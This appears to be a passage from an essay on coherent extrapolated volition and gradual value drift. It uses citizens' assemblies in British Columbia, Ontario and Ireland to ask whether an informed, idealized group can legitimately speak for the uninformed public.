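| 1 | 5° | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.996 | 0.866 |
| 12 | 60° | 0.996 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 90° | 0.996 | 0 |
| 36 | 180° | 0.996 | −1 |

After 36 steps, the person wants the opposite of what she wanted at the start, although each version of her approved only of views close to her own. This happens because "close enough for me to approve" can hold between each step and the next without holding between the first and the last.

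The arrow reverses completely in 36 steps only if every step turns it the same way. If each step were equally likely to turn it left or right, its typical distance from the start after n steps would be about 5√n degrees. That is only 30 degrees after 36 steps, and reaching 180 degrees would take 1,296 steps. Drift is therefore most dangerous when something pushes steadily in one direction, such as an extrapolator's slight bias toward agreeable people.

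An AI could watch for a steady push and stop when it found one, but moral progress may also be steady. A slaveholder who gradually came to see that slavery was wrong would turn the same way at nearly every step. Limiting the total turn to 45 degrees would halt the drift after nine steps, but it would also stop the slaveholder halfway if he needed to turn by 90.

It might help if the AI periodically showed its current result to a group of people who had taken none of the steps. They would see the whole change instead of only the last 5 degrees. But they would be as badly placed to judge it as the people of 1800, so letting them demand a pause and an explanation would make more sense than letting them reverse everything.

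Small steps can also change who does the approving. The commenter points out that a human being isn't a single coherent entity, and that different ways of improving people could shift the balance between their conflicting desires. If the first step slightly strengthens Fred's ambition relative to his affection for his family, his ambition will have slightly more influence on whether he approves the second. In a group, early steps can shift the balance of power. The commenter concludes that every way of idealizing people has drawbacks.

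### British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform

Governments have sometimes educated a small assembly of citizens and then held a public vote on what it decided. Such an assembly is a modest extrapolation of real people, who learn more, think longer and talk to one another, and the public vote serves as the ratification.

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave 160 citizens most of a year to decide whether it should change how it elected its legislature. Organizers sent letters to people drawn at random from the voters' list and chose members by lot from those willing to serve. The members were a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. They studied electoral systems, held public hearings and then deliberated.

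The province used a system in which the candidate with the most votes wins each district. The members considered two alternatives and preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. Under that system, districts elect several representatives and voters rank the candidates. A vote can pass to the voter's next choice if the first choice already has enough votes to win or can't win. The members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend the system to the public.

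In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal to adopt the single transferable vote, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It still failed, because the government had required 60% of the vote across the province as well as majorities in at least 60% of the districts. When the province voted on the system again in 2009, with the same thresholds, support fell to 39.1%.

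In *Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008), Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues studied the first vote. Many voters knew little about the assembly or its proposal, and those who knew more were more likely to vote yes. Some seem to have been persuaded by what they learned about the voting system. Others trusted the recommendation because it came from ordinary people like themselves rather than politicians. People who know about an assembly may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the pattern doesn't prove that publicity alone would have pushed the vote past 60%.

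By 2009 the assembly was a more distant memory, both sides had public money for their campaigns, and the question now asked people to choose between two named systems. The assembly's reasoning was as good as it had been in 2005. If ratification shows that an informed judgement represents the public, it is hard to explain why the same judgement nearly passed and then failed badly four years later.

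Reformers did worse in Ontario, where the assembly voted 94 to 8 for a different new system but only 36.9% of voters supported it in 2007. In *When Citizens Decide* (2011), Patrick Fournier and colleagues compared these two assemblies with one in the Netherlands. They found that the members had learned a great deal, in a process most voters hadn't gone through, and had chosen systems that suited what they wanted from elections.

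### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983, 66.9% of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. An 1861 law already made abortion a crime, and the amendment made it harder for parliament or the courts to lift the ban. Starting in late 2016, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people chosen to resemble the population, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the amendment. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced a decision about abortion.

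In April 2017 the members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment unchanged. They voted 51 to 38 to replace it with a provision allowing parliament to make the law. 64% recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. Newspaper polls had found wide public support for allowing abortion in cases such as rape, but much less for abortion on request, so many commentators thought the assembly had gone further than voters would.

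A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and the government published plans to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In the May 2018 referendum, which needed only a simple majority, 66.4% voted to remove the amendment.

The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that they could safely hold a vote on a liberal proposal than to persuade voters to support one. Most voters told exit pollsters that they had made up their minds long before the campaign. In *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (2020), Johan Elkink and colleagues connected the result with long-term changes in Irish values.

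Ireland's vote had almost exactly reversed in 35 years. Supporters call the change moral progress, and opponents could call it drift. The size of the majority doesn't settle who is right. Part of the change also came from the literal replacement of voters, because nobody under about 53 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983.

### Whether the informed can speak for the uninformed

Both publics leaned the same way as their assemblies, but by much smaller margins. In British Columbia, 95% of the members who voted and 58% of the public supported the final recommendation. In Ireland, 87% of the members and 66% of the public wanted to end the amendment in its existing form. An AI that used the informed group's vote to estimate what actual people wanted would have been badly wrong about British Columbia and much more wrong about Ontario.

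A defender of extrapolation can reply that the AI wasn't trying to measure that. On this view, the assembly shows what voters would think if they had studied the question, and the gap shows the effect of studying. That may be true, but the members were also more willing than other voters to give up their weekends, and they had learned from the same experts and influenced one another. Running several assemblies with different members, experts and materials would help to separate these causes. If all of them had ended up near 95%, it would be much more plausible that most British Columbians would have agreed after a year's study.

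Even then, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would deny that the members could decide for everyone else. In *Deliberation, Participation, and Democratic Legitimacy* (2015), she points out that a random sample resembles the public before its members deliberate. If deliberation changes their minds, they no longer reflect what the public thinks, and other citizens have no more reason to obey them than any other informed minority. This is the same authority charge, applied to living people who had changed their minds about one subject over a few months.

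Some British Columbians nevertheless trusted the assembly, for sensible reasons. The members were neighbours with no obvious stake in the result, and anyone who wondered what had changed their minds could ask them. An idealized self loses this kind of credibility as it moves further from the person it came from. Galaxy Joe knows far more about Joe's future than the assembly knew about elections, but Joe can't meet him and see that they are still alike.

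The voters could also say no without losing much. They kept their existing electoral system and could consider the matter again four years later. For CEV to earn trust in the same way, people would need to hear the case for it while their refusal could still stop it, and they would need to be reasonably safe if they refused.
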